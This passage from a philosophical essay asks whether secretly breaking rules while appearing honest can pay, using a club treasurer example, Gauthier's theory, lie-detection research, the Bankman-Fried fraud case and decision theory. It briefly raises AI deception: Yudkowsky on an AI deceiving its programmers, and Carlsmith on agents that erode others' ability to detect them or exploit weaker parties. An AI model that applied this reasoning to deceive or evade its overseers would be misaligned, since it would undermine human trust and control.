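Yudkowsky argues that redoing the calculation with these dangers in mind may not help, even for a clever person, because whatever corrupted the first calculation may corrupt the second. He would want an AI to shut down automatically if it decided to deceive its programmers, without first considering whether the deception was justified. He also observes that people who think they are smarter than their ethics always argue for more lenient rules, which is good evidence of bias. A treasurer who was simply calculating better than other people should sometimes find that a common practice, such as borrowing from the cash box over a weekend, is riskier than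 everyone thinks.

Still, some people judge more accurately than others. Yudkowsky concedes that the answer to "Am I still dumber than my ethics?" is not automatically yes, and he is unsure whether any injunction should bind people whatever they know. If the treasurer's error is 2.5, she gives up 30 points for every 100 opportunities by never breaching. Henry Sidgwick likewise thought that an enlightened few might rightly make exceptions that most people should not.

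Such a person needs evidence that her judgements are accurate, and this is hard to get. Yudkowsky warns against waiting for a real temptation before deciding whether one is smarter than one's ethics. The treasurer could instead test herself on forecasts in which she has no stake, such as how many members will renew next year. She would learn something about her random errors, but not how far desire distorts her judgement. To measure that, she would have to make forecasts about things she badly wants and check the results. If she tests herself with actual breaches, she takes the risks before she knows whether she should. She also never learns what would have happened in the cases she passed up, and a theft that nobody has noticed this year may still be discovered five years from now.

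### Foresight in experiments

The students who played against a computer in Duffy and colleagues' experiment had a much easier task than the treasurer, because they knew exactly how the computer would respond to a defection. Even so, only about 65% of their choices were optimal. Just over half cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, which could only lose them points because the computer would never cooperate again. Nearly a quarter did so in three or more games.

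Sixteen of the 100 students would have earned more by cooperating in every round of every game, or by defecting in every round. They are like Hare's proles, for whom a crude rule works better than their own judgement. But most students gained something by thinking. The average score was about 3,835 points, compared with 3,600 for either crude rule and 4,050 for the best policy.

The researchers explain the differences between students with the same weighting formula as in the selection example. In their model, a student combines a noisy estimate of what cooperation is worth in this game with a default view formed outside the laboratory. The noisier her estimates, the more she relies on the default. As the model predicts, students who did well on a reasoning test responded more strongly to the chance of another round. The choices of those who did badly were related to how patient they had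 said they were, which should have made no difference. The model assumes a version of premise 6, that people are in effect aware of how noisy their own judgement is, but some of the better students' behaviour casts doubt on this.

These students earned more points, but they were also more likely to gamble on guessing the last round. The chance of another round never changed within a game, so they could not tell when it would end. When that chance was 70%, a student who defected after a run of cooperation gained 45 points if the game stopped there, but lost 60 on average once the possible later rounds are counted. Seven students tried this in at least 7 of the 17 games that lasted more than one round. Only one of the seven ever made the mistake of cooperating after defecting, so they were probably not confused about the rules. They may have enjoyed gambling, but several seem to have thought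 they could predict when a game would end.

Later in the chapter that contains his reply to the Foole, Hobbes remarks that people who are "wise in their own conceit" hardly ever win when they fight people who distrust their own wisdom. He is arguing against Aristotle's view that some men are naturally fit to rule others, and he appeals to experience without giving examples.

Cleverer players seem to do better against human opponents. According to Duffy and colleagues, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos found that people with higher cognitive ability cooperated more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, made fewer mistakes and earned more. One reason may be that players in a standard repeated game learn what their partner did in each round, so an intelligent player can see that defecting will probably make her partner stop cooperating. She might defect if she could hide it. Proto and colleagues also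 counted a defection straight after mutual cooperation as a mistake, but Duffy and colleagues point out that some of these defections may have been deliberate, by players trying to guess the last round.

### The case of Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX, once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange. He testified before Congress and had celebrities advertise the company, so he had a great deal of trust to lose. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, the trading firm he controlled, testified at his 2023 trial that he described himself as a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by how much good they do overall, and that he did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view.

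The courts found that he had broken both rules. Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, quotes the appeal judges as saying that he publicly reassured customers, investors and regulators that the funds were safe while using FTX as "his own personal piggy bank". He spent customers' money on property, political contributions and investments, and falsified business records to conceal the transfers. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers were short about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

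A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried on all seven counts in November 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026). The judge also found that he had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand. On 12 June 2026 the federal appeals court in Manhattan upheld the conviction. It also upheld an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). In September he asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision, as Law360 reported in *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* (2026).

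Bankman-Fried's main argument on appeal was that the trial judge should have let him present evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would have been repaid in full in time. The appeal judges answered that he had defrauded the customers as soon as he transferred their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (quoted in ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). This is close to Moore's view that society should punish even a justified exception. It also means that Bankman-Fried could have been right about the investments and still wrong about whether the transfers were worth the risk. To judge that, he would have had to estimate how likely he was to be caught before he could return the money, and what would happen to him if he was.

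He professed to aim at the general good, so he is not a clear example of the knave, who wants the gains for himself. He is closer to the man who robs banks for the greater good. The appeal judges' account of his spending suggests that he may have cooked his reasoning, in Hare's sense, until what was good for him also seemed good for the world. But his fraud conviction does not settle whether he sincerely believed in his cause.

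One case can show that a very successful person with a reputation for brilliance may still misjudge when to break a rule, but it cannot show that hypocrisy usually fails. By Hobbes's standard, the outcome of a gamble does not prove whether it was reasonable. Courts also see only the cheats who are found out. An executive who secretly used customers' money in the same way, but returned it before anyone noticed, would keep his reputation, and we could not count him.

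## Hiding one's intentions from other people

To satisfy premise 5, a strategic hypocrite has to hide both her breaches, such as the forty pounds missing from the accounts, and her willingness to commit them, which is there before she has stolen anything. In the earlier sums, the members could learn about the treasurer's policy only by discovering a breach. If they can also sense what kind of person she is, they may never give her the cash box, and her policy will leave her worse off even if she never gets to use it.

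David Gauthier based the best-known modern argument for honesty on this difficulty in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

### Constrained and straightforward maximisers

Gauthier compares straightforward maximisers with constrained maximisers. A straightforward maximiser always does what benefits him most, so he keeps an agreement only if breaking it would benefit him less. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them, even when breaking them would benefit her more. She is still hard to exploit because, as Mintoff (1993) explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, she acts like a straightforward maximiser when she expects the other person not to cooperate.

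Straightforward and constrained maximisers can be hard to tell apart by their behaviour. McClennen (1988) points out in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that both can be expected to return cooperation for cooperation in a series of prisoner's dilemmas. In the last round, only the constrained maximiser still cooperates with a partner she expects to be like herself. A treasurer who is a straightforward maximiser, for example, might keep accurate accounts for ten years and then empty the cash box the week before she emigrates.

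Suppose first that people are transparent, so that everyone can see which kind everyone else is. In Ann and Ben's game, a straightforward maximiser then gets 1 point from every meeting, because nobody will keep the rule with him. A constrained maximiser gets 2 points when she meets another constrained maximiser and 1 point otherwise. If half the people she meets are constrained, she averages 1.5 points. The straightforward maximiser would most like to be trusted and then defect, but as McClennen notes, he cannot hope for this if others know what he is. The constrained maximiser does better because she gets more chances to cooperate, even though she passes up the extra gain from defecting each time.

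Mintoff finds a gap in this argument. If Ann and Ben will each cooperate only if they expect the other to, both may wait and neither may cooperate. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking for something more definite, a readiness to return cooperation when moving second. In the version of the game where Ann moves first, Ben would keep the rule after seeing her keep it. If each can see this readiness in the other, neither has to guess what the other expects.

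If people are opaque, so that nobody can tell the two kinds apart, others will treat a straightforward maximiser exactly as they treat a constrained one. He loses no opportunities, and he gets 3 points instead of 2 whenever someone trusts him. The best policy is then to appear constrained while acting as a straightforward maximiser, which is strategic hypocrisy.

Gauthier thinks that real people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. The central argument, as Koons (1994) puts it in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, is that people are more likely to think you are a constrained maximiser if you are one, and those they think are constrained get more chances to cooperate. But constrained maximisers will sometimes fail to recognise each other, and straightforward maximisers will sometimes fool them. Whether honesty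 is the better policy depends on how often each of these things happens.

### Gauthier's condition

Gauthier gives exploiting someone a value of 1 and being exploited a value of 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u″ and non-cooperation is worth u′, with u″ the larger of the two and both between 0 and 1. People meet at random. The model has three probabilities:

- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
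- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate when they meet.
- q is the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one when they meet.

If nothing special happens, everyone gets u′. A constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ if she meets another constrained maximiser and they recognise each other, which has probability rp. She loses u′ if she meets a straightforward maximiser who exploits her, which has probability (1 − r)q. Her expected payoff is therefore

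C = u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser improves on u′ only by exploiting a constrained one, which has probability rq and gains him 1 − u′. His expected payoff is

S = u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Constraint is the better disposition if C is larger than S, which is true when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′)).

The left side measures how well people tell the two kinds apart. The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term measures the danger of being exploited, which grows as honest people become rarer.

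If we divide Ann and Ben's points by three, exploitation is worth 1, cooperation 2/3, non-cooperation 1/3 and being exploited 0. Suppose that half the population is constrained, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2. Constraint then yields 1/3 + 0.133 − 0.033, or about 0.433, while pretence yields 1/3 + 0.067, or 0.400. The ratio p/q is 4, above the 3 that the condition requires, so constraint is the better policy.

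Honesty would not pay if people were much worse at telling constrained maximisers from straightforward ones. In an earlier paper, Gauthier argued that constraint pays because a constrained maximiser has some chance of making and keeping agreements, while a straightforward one has none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) corrects this argument by adding that the chance must be large enough to make up for the times she is exploited.

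The calculation also assumes that everyone else's disposition stays the same while one person chooses hers. Mintoff finds this inconsistent, since Gauthier's agents are supposed to take into account that others are choosing too. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the model by including accidental exploitation, but still concludes that the model can be argued to apply only to a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to show that a whole society of rational people would be honest. It matters less for the treasurer, who is roughly in the position Franssen describes, since she is joining a club whose members mostly follow the rules out of habit and wants to know what would be best for her.

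### A better deceiver than most

Suppose that one person can exploit constrained maximisers in 40% of her meetings with them, while everyone else still manages only 20%. She gets 0.433 if she is honest, the same as other honest people, and 1/3 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.467, if she pretends. Gauthier's argument still gives everyone else a reason to be honest, but it fails for her, and she is the person premise 5 describes. With these numbers, pretending is better for anyone whose success rate is above 30%.

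The table shows how the payoffs change with the share of constrained maximisers.

| Share of constrained maximisers | Constraint | Ordinary pretence | Pretence by the gifted deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.400 |
| 50% | 0.433 | 0.400 | 0.467 |
| 90% | 0.567 | 0.453 | 0.573 |

The gifted deceiver always does best by pretending, but she gains almost nothing over being honest when nearly everyone else is honest, because an honest person then has many partners to cooperate with and little to fear from cheats. If everyone else were honest, she would get a payoff of 0.6 whether she pretended or was honest.

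The example is biased against honesty, because it ignores the possibility that someone who is good at seeming trustworthy may also be good at getting people to trust her when she deserves it. If honest people always recognised her as honest, so that her own p was 1, constraint would also be worth 0.467 to her in the evenly divided population. General charm helps honest people too, so only a specific talent for deception, such as keeping a straight face or remembering a false story, favours pretence.

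On the other hand, Mintoff notes that Gauthier's argument compares only two dispositions, and a knave has a third, which is to keep most agreements and break a few. Browne (*Morality and rationality*, 2005) concludes that Gauthier fails to show that constraint pays better than what the Foole and the knave recommend. A small extension of the example shows why this is plausible. Suppose that a knave exploits only one in five of the honest people who trust her and cooperates with the rest. In the evenly divided population, honest people trust a constrained maximiser in 80% of their meetings, but the knave does better than the constrained maximiser as long as they trust her in more than 67%. If they trust her in 75%, she gets 0.450. They have little to notice, since she behaves honestly on most days and may not be planning anything.

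She would, however, have to hide how talented she is. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* points out that people cannot settle on a disposition in Gauthier's model unless everyone knows how well each person detects others' dispositions. But if the members knew they were bad at reading this treasurer, they would be more careful with her.

Suppose half of all people are honest, and honest people are four times as likely as pretenders to look honest. Someone who looks honest then has an 80% chance of being honest. For a known gifted deceiver, who is better at looking honest when she pretends, the figure falls to 67%. Trusting her is still worthwhile, because cooperation pays in this example whenever the probability is above 50%. But the club's members might also work out that pretending pays her better than honesty. They should then expect her to pretend, and looking honest would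 no longer help her. A treasurer who is good at deceiving people should therefore probably hide this skill from the members.

### Who is protected by being hard to fool

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that, under Gauthier's theory, people's protection from a particular deceiver depends on how well they can detect him. Bob may be safe from a clumsy con artist, who has good reason to deal with him honestly, but not from a more skilful one. If Bob bought a lie detector, the skilful one would then have a reason to treat him fairly too. Carlsmith finds it odd that someone could escape moral constraints by getting better at hiding his intentions. He also notes that an agent who was rational in Gauthier's sense would look for chances to make other people worse at detecting cheats, as long as they would still cooperate with him.

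Being hard to fool does not guarantee protection from others. Carlsmith imagines a strong man who could trade favours with a weaker one, but who would gain slightly more by burning him alive. Gauthier's argument gives the strong man no reason to hold back, because it supports restraint only towards people who are worth cooperating with. Carlsmith thinks this matters for predicting how advanced AI systems would treat people much weaker than they are.

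The objection is strong against Gauthier's claim to have found a basis for morality, because a pickpocket who robs a blind man wrongs him at least as much as one who robs a man with good eyesight. But it does not show that Gauthier is wrong about what is rational for selfish people. If anything, it supports the knave, who would agree that he has less reason to be honest with people who are easier to fool.

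Gauthier said that constrained maximisers need to be good at detecting other people's dispositions, and that those who neglect this ability will not benefit from constraint. This gives honest people a reason to practise detecting deception, but practice does not help them much against someone who is still better at deceiving than they are at detecting.

### Emotions that give people away

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank gives a reason to think that honest people can recognise each other. He asks readers to imagine losing an envelope at a crowded concert, with a thousand dollars in cash inside and their name and address on the front. Most people can think of someone outside their family who they feel sure would return it. They have probably never seen that person find an envelope full of money, so Frank thinks their confidence comes largely from what they know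 of the person's feelings.

According to Frank, emotions such as guilt and sympathy can make someone trustworthy when calculation would not. Someone who would feel terrible about stealing does not steal even when nobody would find out, so she is a good partner for ventures in which cheating would go unnoticed. This benefits her only if others can tell that she has these feelings. Frank argues that they often can, because emotions show in the face, voice and posture, and these signs are hard to control deliberately. A cheat would find it much harder to blush at the right moment than to say that he would feel guilty.

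If Frank is right, the treasurer cannot get the full benefits of honesty by deciding to look honest. She would need to feel what an honest person feels, and then she would not want to take the money. She might give away less about her intentions if she half believed she was honest, but self-deception has its own problems.

Frank does not claim that the signs are perfect, and his theory leaves some room for cheats. As Myagkov and Orbell summarise it in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, he expects evolution to equip people to scrutinise potential partners only until the effort of further scrutiny outweighs the benefit. The benefit is smaller when cheats are rare. For example, members of a club where nobody has ever stolen anything have little reason to study their treasurer's face for signs of dishonesty. Myagkov and Orbell add that the same reasoning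 applies to cheats, who benefit from getting better at deception. Since a cheat gains more from a successful deception than an honest person gains from cooperating, evolution might even have favoured deceivers.

### Predicting who will cooperate

Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) tested whether strangers could predict each other's choices. Participants talked in groups of three for half an hour, then played a prisoner's dilemma with each of their two partners. They made their choices in private and predicted what each partner would do. About 74% of choices were cooperative. When participants predicted that a partner would cooperate, they were right 81% of the time. When they predicted defection, they were right 57% of the time, compared with the 26% expected from random guessing.

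These results show that people are translucent, at least after a conversation. But they are less encouraging for honest people than they first appear, because the participants did not predict defection very often. The percentages imply that they foresaw only about 40% of the defections, though they correctly expected cooperation in about 89% of the cases where the partner did cooperate.

These figures are a rough guide to Gauthier's p and q, and their ratio is about 1.5. With the payoffs used above and 74% of people cooperating, honesty is the better choice only if the ratio is above about 2.4, so pretence would have been better even for an ordinary defector. The result depends heavily on the payoffs, though. If cooperation were worth 0.9 and non-cooperation 0.1, the threshold would be only about 1.2, and honesty would be comfortably better. Half an hour of conversation may therefore be enough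 to make honesty the better choice between business partners who would gain a great deal by working together, but not between people who could do nearly as well alone.

People seem to do much worse if they cannot talk. Myagkov and Orbell ran experiments with 234 political science students, who played for points towards class credit. They first measured how often each student cooperated in five prisoner's dilemmas with unknown partners, and about three-quarters never cooperated. The students then sat in full view of each other and chose whom to play with, without speaking or learning how anyone had behaved.

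The researchers expected the students to choose partners no better than chance, but the students did worse than chance. When they could choose freely, the most cooperative students went unpicked 23% of the time in the first set of experiments and 21% in the second, compared with only 7% and 8% for students who had never cooperated. In another condition, students bid for partners in an auction. In the second set of experiments, bids for students who had never cooperated were above average 59% of the time, compared with 21% for the most cooperative.

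Myagkov and Orbell conclude that people who intended to defect were better at manipulating others than others were at reading them. But only 27 of the students were in the most cooperative group, and the researchers could not say how the defectors did it. The students had little to judge by except appearance, so they may have picked people who looked attractive or confident. That would still be bad for honest people, but it would not show that the defectors were skilled at deceiving others.

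The difference between the two experiments suggests that people learn more from talking to someone than from looking at them. Club members normally talk to a candidate before making her treasurer, but conversation also gives a good liar more chances to deceive them.

### How well people detect lies

Psychologists have tested lie detection more directly, usually by asking people to watch strangers and judge who is lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of studies with more than 24,000 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

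Premise 5 also requires that some people hide things better than others. Bond and DePaulo (2008) analyzed 247 samples and found that people hardly differ in their ability to detect lies. After correcting for luck, the standard deviation in the percentage of lies that judges detected was less than one percentage point. People differed more as liars, and some seemed more believable than others whether or not they were telling the truth. Bond and DePaulo concluded that whether a lie succeeds depends more on the liar's credibility than on any other difference between individuals, including the judge's skill.

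This is good evidence for premise 5 for single lies to strangers. Whether people believe the treasurer depends more on how credible she is than on who is judging her, and the club could not protect itself by finding a member who is unusually good at spotting liars. But an honest face would also help her when she is telling the truth. In the evenly divided population, pretence is worthwhile if her chance of being trusted as a pretender is at least half her chance of being trusted as an honest person, minus 0.1. Someone whom people believe almost equally often in either case easily meets this condition.

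It is less clear whether good liars know they are good at it. Brianna Verigin and colleagues (2019) asked 194 people how well they could deceive others and how they went about it. Those who rated themselves more highly reported telling more lies, mostly about unimportant matters and often face to face with friends or colleagues. They said they mixed lies with the truth and kept their stories simple and plausible. The treasurer's accounts would fit this description, since nearly every line is true.

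But the researchers asked people how well they lied and did not test them, so some of these people may only have thought they were good liars. Someone who tells many small lies will seldom hear about the ones that failed, because it is awkward to accuse a friend of lying about why he was late. He could easily come to think he had fooled everyone. This is a problem for premise 6, even if premise 5 is true.

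### Keeping up a pretence for years

A participant in a laboratory study typically lies once to strangers who can't check what he says, and he loses little if they don't believe him. The treasurer, by contrast, has to deceive the same people for years, and they can look at the books, talk to the visiting team, and compare what she told each of them.

People seldom catch liars by watching them. Hee Sun Park and colleagues (2002) asked students to remember a time when they had discovered that someone had lied to them. Most had found out later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession. Very few had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time, so most of these liars would have been caught even if they had shown no signs of lying.

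People who tell each other what they notice are much harder to deceive, even if none of them is observant. Suppose each of 20 members has a 1% chance per year of noticing something wrong, independently of the others. After five years, any particular member has only about a 5% chance of having noticed anything. But the chance that at least one of them has is about 63%, and if that member tells the rest, they will all know. The chance that they all find out would be lower if they depended on the same evidence, since a set of accounts that satisfies one member will probably satisfy the others, or if members who noticed something kept quiet because they liked her.

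Time can also help the treasurer. Members who have trusted her for years may stop checking, and they may explain away a missing receipt that would have worried them in her first month. Unlike a participant in an experiment, she can choose when to lie, for example by waiting until the only attentive member is on holiday.

Myagkov and Orbell expect cheats to do worse outside the laboratory, where people can learn from experience, gossip about each other and enforce contracts. They suggest that deception might work particularly well in societies that have begun to allow free trade but still lack reliable contract law. By the same reasoning, a hypocrite who can choose her victims would do better to cheat tourists who leave after a week and never meet each other than members of a sports club who drink together every Friday.

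## Choosing a policy and choosing an act

Suppose the members of the treasurer's club read people so well that honesty is her best policy. She realises this, makes herself honest, and gets the cash box. Ten years later, in the week before she emigrates, a visiting team pays her forty pounds that nobody will ever ask about. By premise 1, a selfish agent's rational policy is the one with the highest expected payoff, which for her was honesty. But her honesty has already earned her all the trust she can use, so she would now gain more by keeping the money than by banking it, and premise 1 doesn't settle which she should do.

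### From the disposition to the act

Gauthier's answer in *Morals by Agreement* is that she should bank it. His argument has three steps:

1. A disposition is rational if one can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other.
2. An act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition.
3. Translucent people do best as constrained maximisers.

It follows that keeping a fair agreement can be rational even when breaking it would bring a greater benefit. Most economists would reject the second step. They judge each act by its own expected results, so they would predict that a selfish treasurer would keep the money.

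Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defends his approach with a story adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better if they helped each other harvest. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. Once his neighbour has helped him, he will gain nothing by helping in return, and he will have no reputation to protect. The neighbour realises this and doesn't help, so each man harvests alone.

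The farmer would be better off if he could sincerely promise to return the help, even though he would then have to do it. But he cannot sincerely promise this if he knows he will have sufficient reason to break his word. Judging every act by its consequences therefore makes his life go worse by his own standard. Gauthier concludes that the farmer should give more weight to the fact that returning the help is part of the best overall course of action he could have chosen.

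The story assumes that the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and that the farmer is a poor deceiver. Gauthier admits that an insincere promise sometimes works better, but he sets those cases aside. They may be typical, however, for someone who satisfies premise 5. If her best disposition is to look honest and cheat in secret, then by Gauthier's second step her thefts are rational too.

### Rational irrationality

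In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) agrees that it can be rational to make oneself honest, but denies that it must then be rational to act honestly. He imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless, and prepares to leave. Meanwhile the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. These acts do no good, since the robber was already convinced. Taking the drug was rational, but Gauthier's second step implies that burning the manuscripts was rational too, which is hard to believe.

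In a milder example from Carlsmith, Eccentric Ed offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose you, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" with enough enthusiasm. You press it and take the money. At home, your roommate makes a breakthrough on her jigsaw puzzle and shouts the word. You would have been foolish to turn Ed down, but tearing out your hair now gains you nothing, and Carlsmith leans towards saying that doing so would not be rational.

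He adds that the inference looks even worse if it covers dispositions that people never acquired. Someone who foolishly refused Ed's offer would then have to tear out her hair even though she never became rich. Gauthier needs some principle of this kind, because he bases morality on a bargain that people would have made in a situation they were never in.

*On the Rationalist* discusses a related puzzle in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who intends, by midnight, to drink a toxin that causes a day of pain. The money is for the intention, so drinking the toxin adds only the pain. The paper rejects Gauthier's argument that drinking it would still be rational, and another argument for the same conclusion that treats the intention as a promise to oneself. The puzzle is closer to the farmer's problem than the hair-pulling case is, because Ed's button spares you from having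 to form the intention yourself. Without a button, you may be unable to intend something you know you will have no reason to do.

Sobel (1987), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, rejects even Gauthier's first step, that a disposition is rational if having it benefits the agent. He makes the same point about desires, using the example of a man who is sure that only people who do not want wealth become wealthy. The man might then have good reason to try to stop wanting wealth, but that would not make his desire for it irrational.

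Gauthier originally argued that, by the standard theory of self-interest, people who accept that theory should switch to his. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with the objection that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, its support for switching is worthless. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, replies that the theories disagree only about some choices that involve other people's reactions. The standard theory could therefore be right about which policy to adopt, even if Gauthier's is the right theory overall. This avoids Kagan's dilemma, but Dean accepts that a defender of Gauthier still has to explain why it matters that a theory's followers do badly by its own standard.

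If Parfit is right, the treasurer was rational to make herself honest, but she acts irrationally when she banks the last forty pounds. This may make no difference to the club, because if she has become too honest to steal, the members get their money either way. Whether the act is rational matters more if she can still change her mind.

### Gauthier's revisions

Parfit pressed this point with an example in which two people share a desert island. One has a bomb and regularly makes threats, so the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second gives him a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for the second to refuse and die, and Gauthier at first accepted this.

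Gauthier later required that people still have reason to think they gained by acquiring the disposition. Parfit replied that ignoring threats might have saved the man's life years ago, so that he has gained overall, but this gives him no reason to die for a coconut today. Gauthier could say instead that a disposition must be worth having at the time of the act. But honesty is useful mainly while people are negotiating agreements, and Parfit points out that we could break some promises "secretly and swiftly". At that moment it would be better to be selfish, if only for long enough to break the promise, and the treasurer with forty pounds in her hand is in this position.

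Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer gains nothing more from his honest disposition, so by Gauthier's own test he should drop it. The neighbour can foresee this and will not help. MacIntosh (2022), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, calls this the reversion problem. Dean considers it perverse to drop the disposition at that point, since the best policy for a situation cannot become the wrong one just because the situation arises. That seems right if people choose a policy once and cannot change it. But someone who can change without anyone noticing would do even better by being honest only until the help arrives.

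Gauthier offered a new test in *Assure and Threaten*. As MacIntosh explains it, you should act on an intention only if you still expect to end up better off than if you had never formed it. The farmer's promise passes, because harvesting together and returning the help is better than harvesting alone. A threat of nuclear retaliation fails, because a country that carries it out ends up worse off than if it had never made the threat. After ten years in the job, the treasurer can give up the forty pounds and still be far better off than if she had never promised to be honest. She passes the test if the members would have given the job only to someone who meant the promise. If a false promise would have worked equally well, her case is not the kind Gauthier is discussing.

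MacIntosh thinks the reversion problem defeats the new test as well, and proposes that people change what they want. The farmer would have to start caring more about keeping his promise than about saving a week's work. He would then most want to return the help, and nobody would have to explain how acting against his own aims could be rational. This is a coherent way for a selfish person to become trustworthy, but it works by making him less selfish. MacIntosh's proposal brings Gauthier's argument close to Frank's, in which people are reliable because of what they feel.

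In his later essays, Gauthier gave up the idea that rational people maximise. Hurley's *Rational Deliberation*, a review of the collection that contains those essays, describes the view that replaced it. On this view, rational people do their part in bringing about a Pareto-optimal outcome, one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the prisoner's dilemma they cooperate, provided the other player does too.

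However, Pareto-optimality alone does not rule out strategic hypocrisy. If Ann keeps the rule and Ben secretly breaks it, Ann gets 0 points and Ben gets 3, and no other result would improve Ann's score without lowering Ben's. Gauthier excludes such outcomes by also requiring that cooperation be fair and that nobody benefit by making someone else worse off. The knave has no selfish reason to accept that requirement. Gauthier also compares morality to friendship, whose benefits are available only to people who act for their friends' sake. This comparison is harder for the knave to answer, but a good imitation of honesty may get him everything he wants from the club.

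### Whether a hypocrite can commit herself

A strategic hypocrite has a similar problem. Her policy is to judge each case separately and do whatever serves her interests, and others may detect this disposition. It also makes it hard for her to make binding commitments, which she will sometimes need.

Suppose the captain of the visiting team agrees to tell the members that his team used the pitch for free, in return for half of the forty pounds. He needs to believe that the treasurer will not blame him if someone asks questions. She would like to assure him of this, but she knows she would betray him if she gained by it, so she is in the farmer's position. She could try to deceive him too, but he is harder to fool than the members because he already knows that she cheats people who trust her.

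The captain may later demand money from the treasurer to keep quiet, a problem she would not have if she were honest. In the earlier model, exposure would lose her 190 points of future trust. If she considers each demand on its merits and expects it to be the last, she will pay anything worth less than that. A blackmailer who understands this will ask for a great deal. She would be safer if, like the man on Parfit's island, she always ignored threats and the captain knew it. But she cannot simply decide to be such a person when she knows that paying will look better each time.

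The hypocrite might manage to become loyal to her accomplices while remaining disloyal to the members. Gauthier's argument would then apply to her dealings with those accomplices, and she would have to give up some profitable betrayals to get their help. A hypocrite who works alone needs no such loyalty, so she has good reason to avoid schemes that require a partner.

### When people reason alike

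So far, the treasurer's policy has affected other people only through what they notice about her. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested that people's choices could also be linked by the way they reason. If Ann and Ben are both rational and face the same problem, they should reach the same conclusion. Either both will keep the rule and get 2 points each, or both will break it and get 1 each. Both should therefore keep it, by a kind of reasoning Hofstadter called superrationality.

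He tried it on twenty friends, asking each to make a single choice that would count in a prisoner's dilemma against every other friend. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Fourteen of them defected and earned $43 each, but everyone would have earned $57 if all twenty had cooperated.

Clearly people do not all reason alike, but the argument needs only a fairly strong resemblance. Suppose Ann thinks that Ben will make the same choice as she does with probability c. She can then expect

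keeping the rule: 2c

breaking the rule: 3(1 − c) + c = 3 − 2c.

Keeping it is better if c is above 3/4.

Causal decision theorists, who judge an act only by what it causes, reject this calculation. Ann's choice has no effect on Ben's, so breaking the rule gains her a point whatever he does. Her choice may be evidence of what Ben will do, but they think that is no reason to choose one act over another.

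Under Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if she were determining the output of her decision procedure wherever it is used. If Ben reasons exactly as Ann does, he must reach the same conclusion, just as two calculators must give the same answer to the same sum. Suppose instead that dishonest treasurers tend to have dishonest brothers because of how their parents raised them. A treasurer who stole would have some evidence that her brother steals too, but under functional decision theory this is not a reason against stealing, because her reasoning does not determine his behaviour.

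Functional decision theory also applies when one person predicts another. The neighbour decides whether to help by predicting what the farmer will conclude after the harvest. If he predicts accurately, his forecast depends on the same reasoning as the farmer's later decision, so the farmer should return the help. Ed, by contrast, paid for a button press and made no prediction, so you should leave your hair alone. The theory therefore gives Gauthier the result he wants for the farmer without the general rule that every act from a useful disposition is rational. Carlsmith suggests that people who want to call such promise-keeping rational should look to theories of this kind. But he warns that theories that judge a policy from an earlier point of view must specify which one, and real life offers no obvious choice.

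A causal decision theorist will agree with Parfit that the farmer should make himself trustworthy beforehand if he can, but that once he has received the help, he only loses by returning it.

### Unlike the victims, but like other hypocrites

Most of the club's members pay their subscriptions out of habit and will go on paying whatever the treasurer concludes about the forty pounds. They are not asking themselves the question she faces. If she is also much better than they are at working out consequences, they cannot predict her by imagining what they would do in her place. Shared reasoning therefore gives her little reason to spare them.

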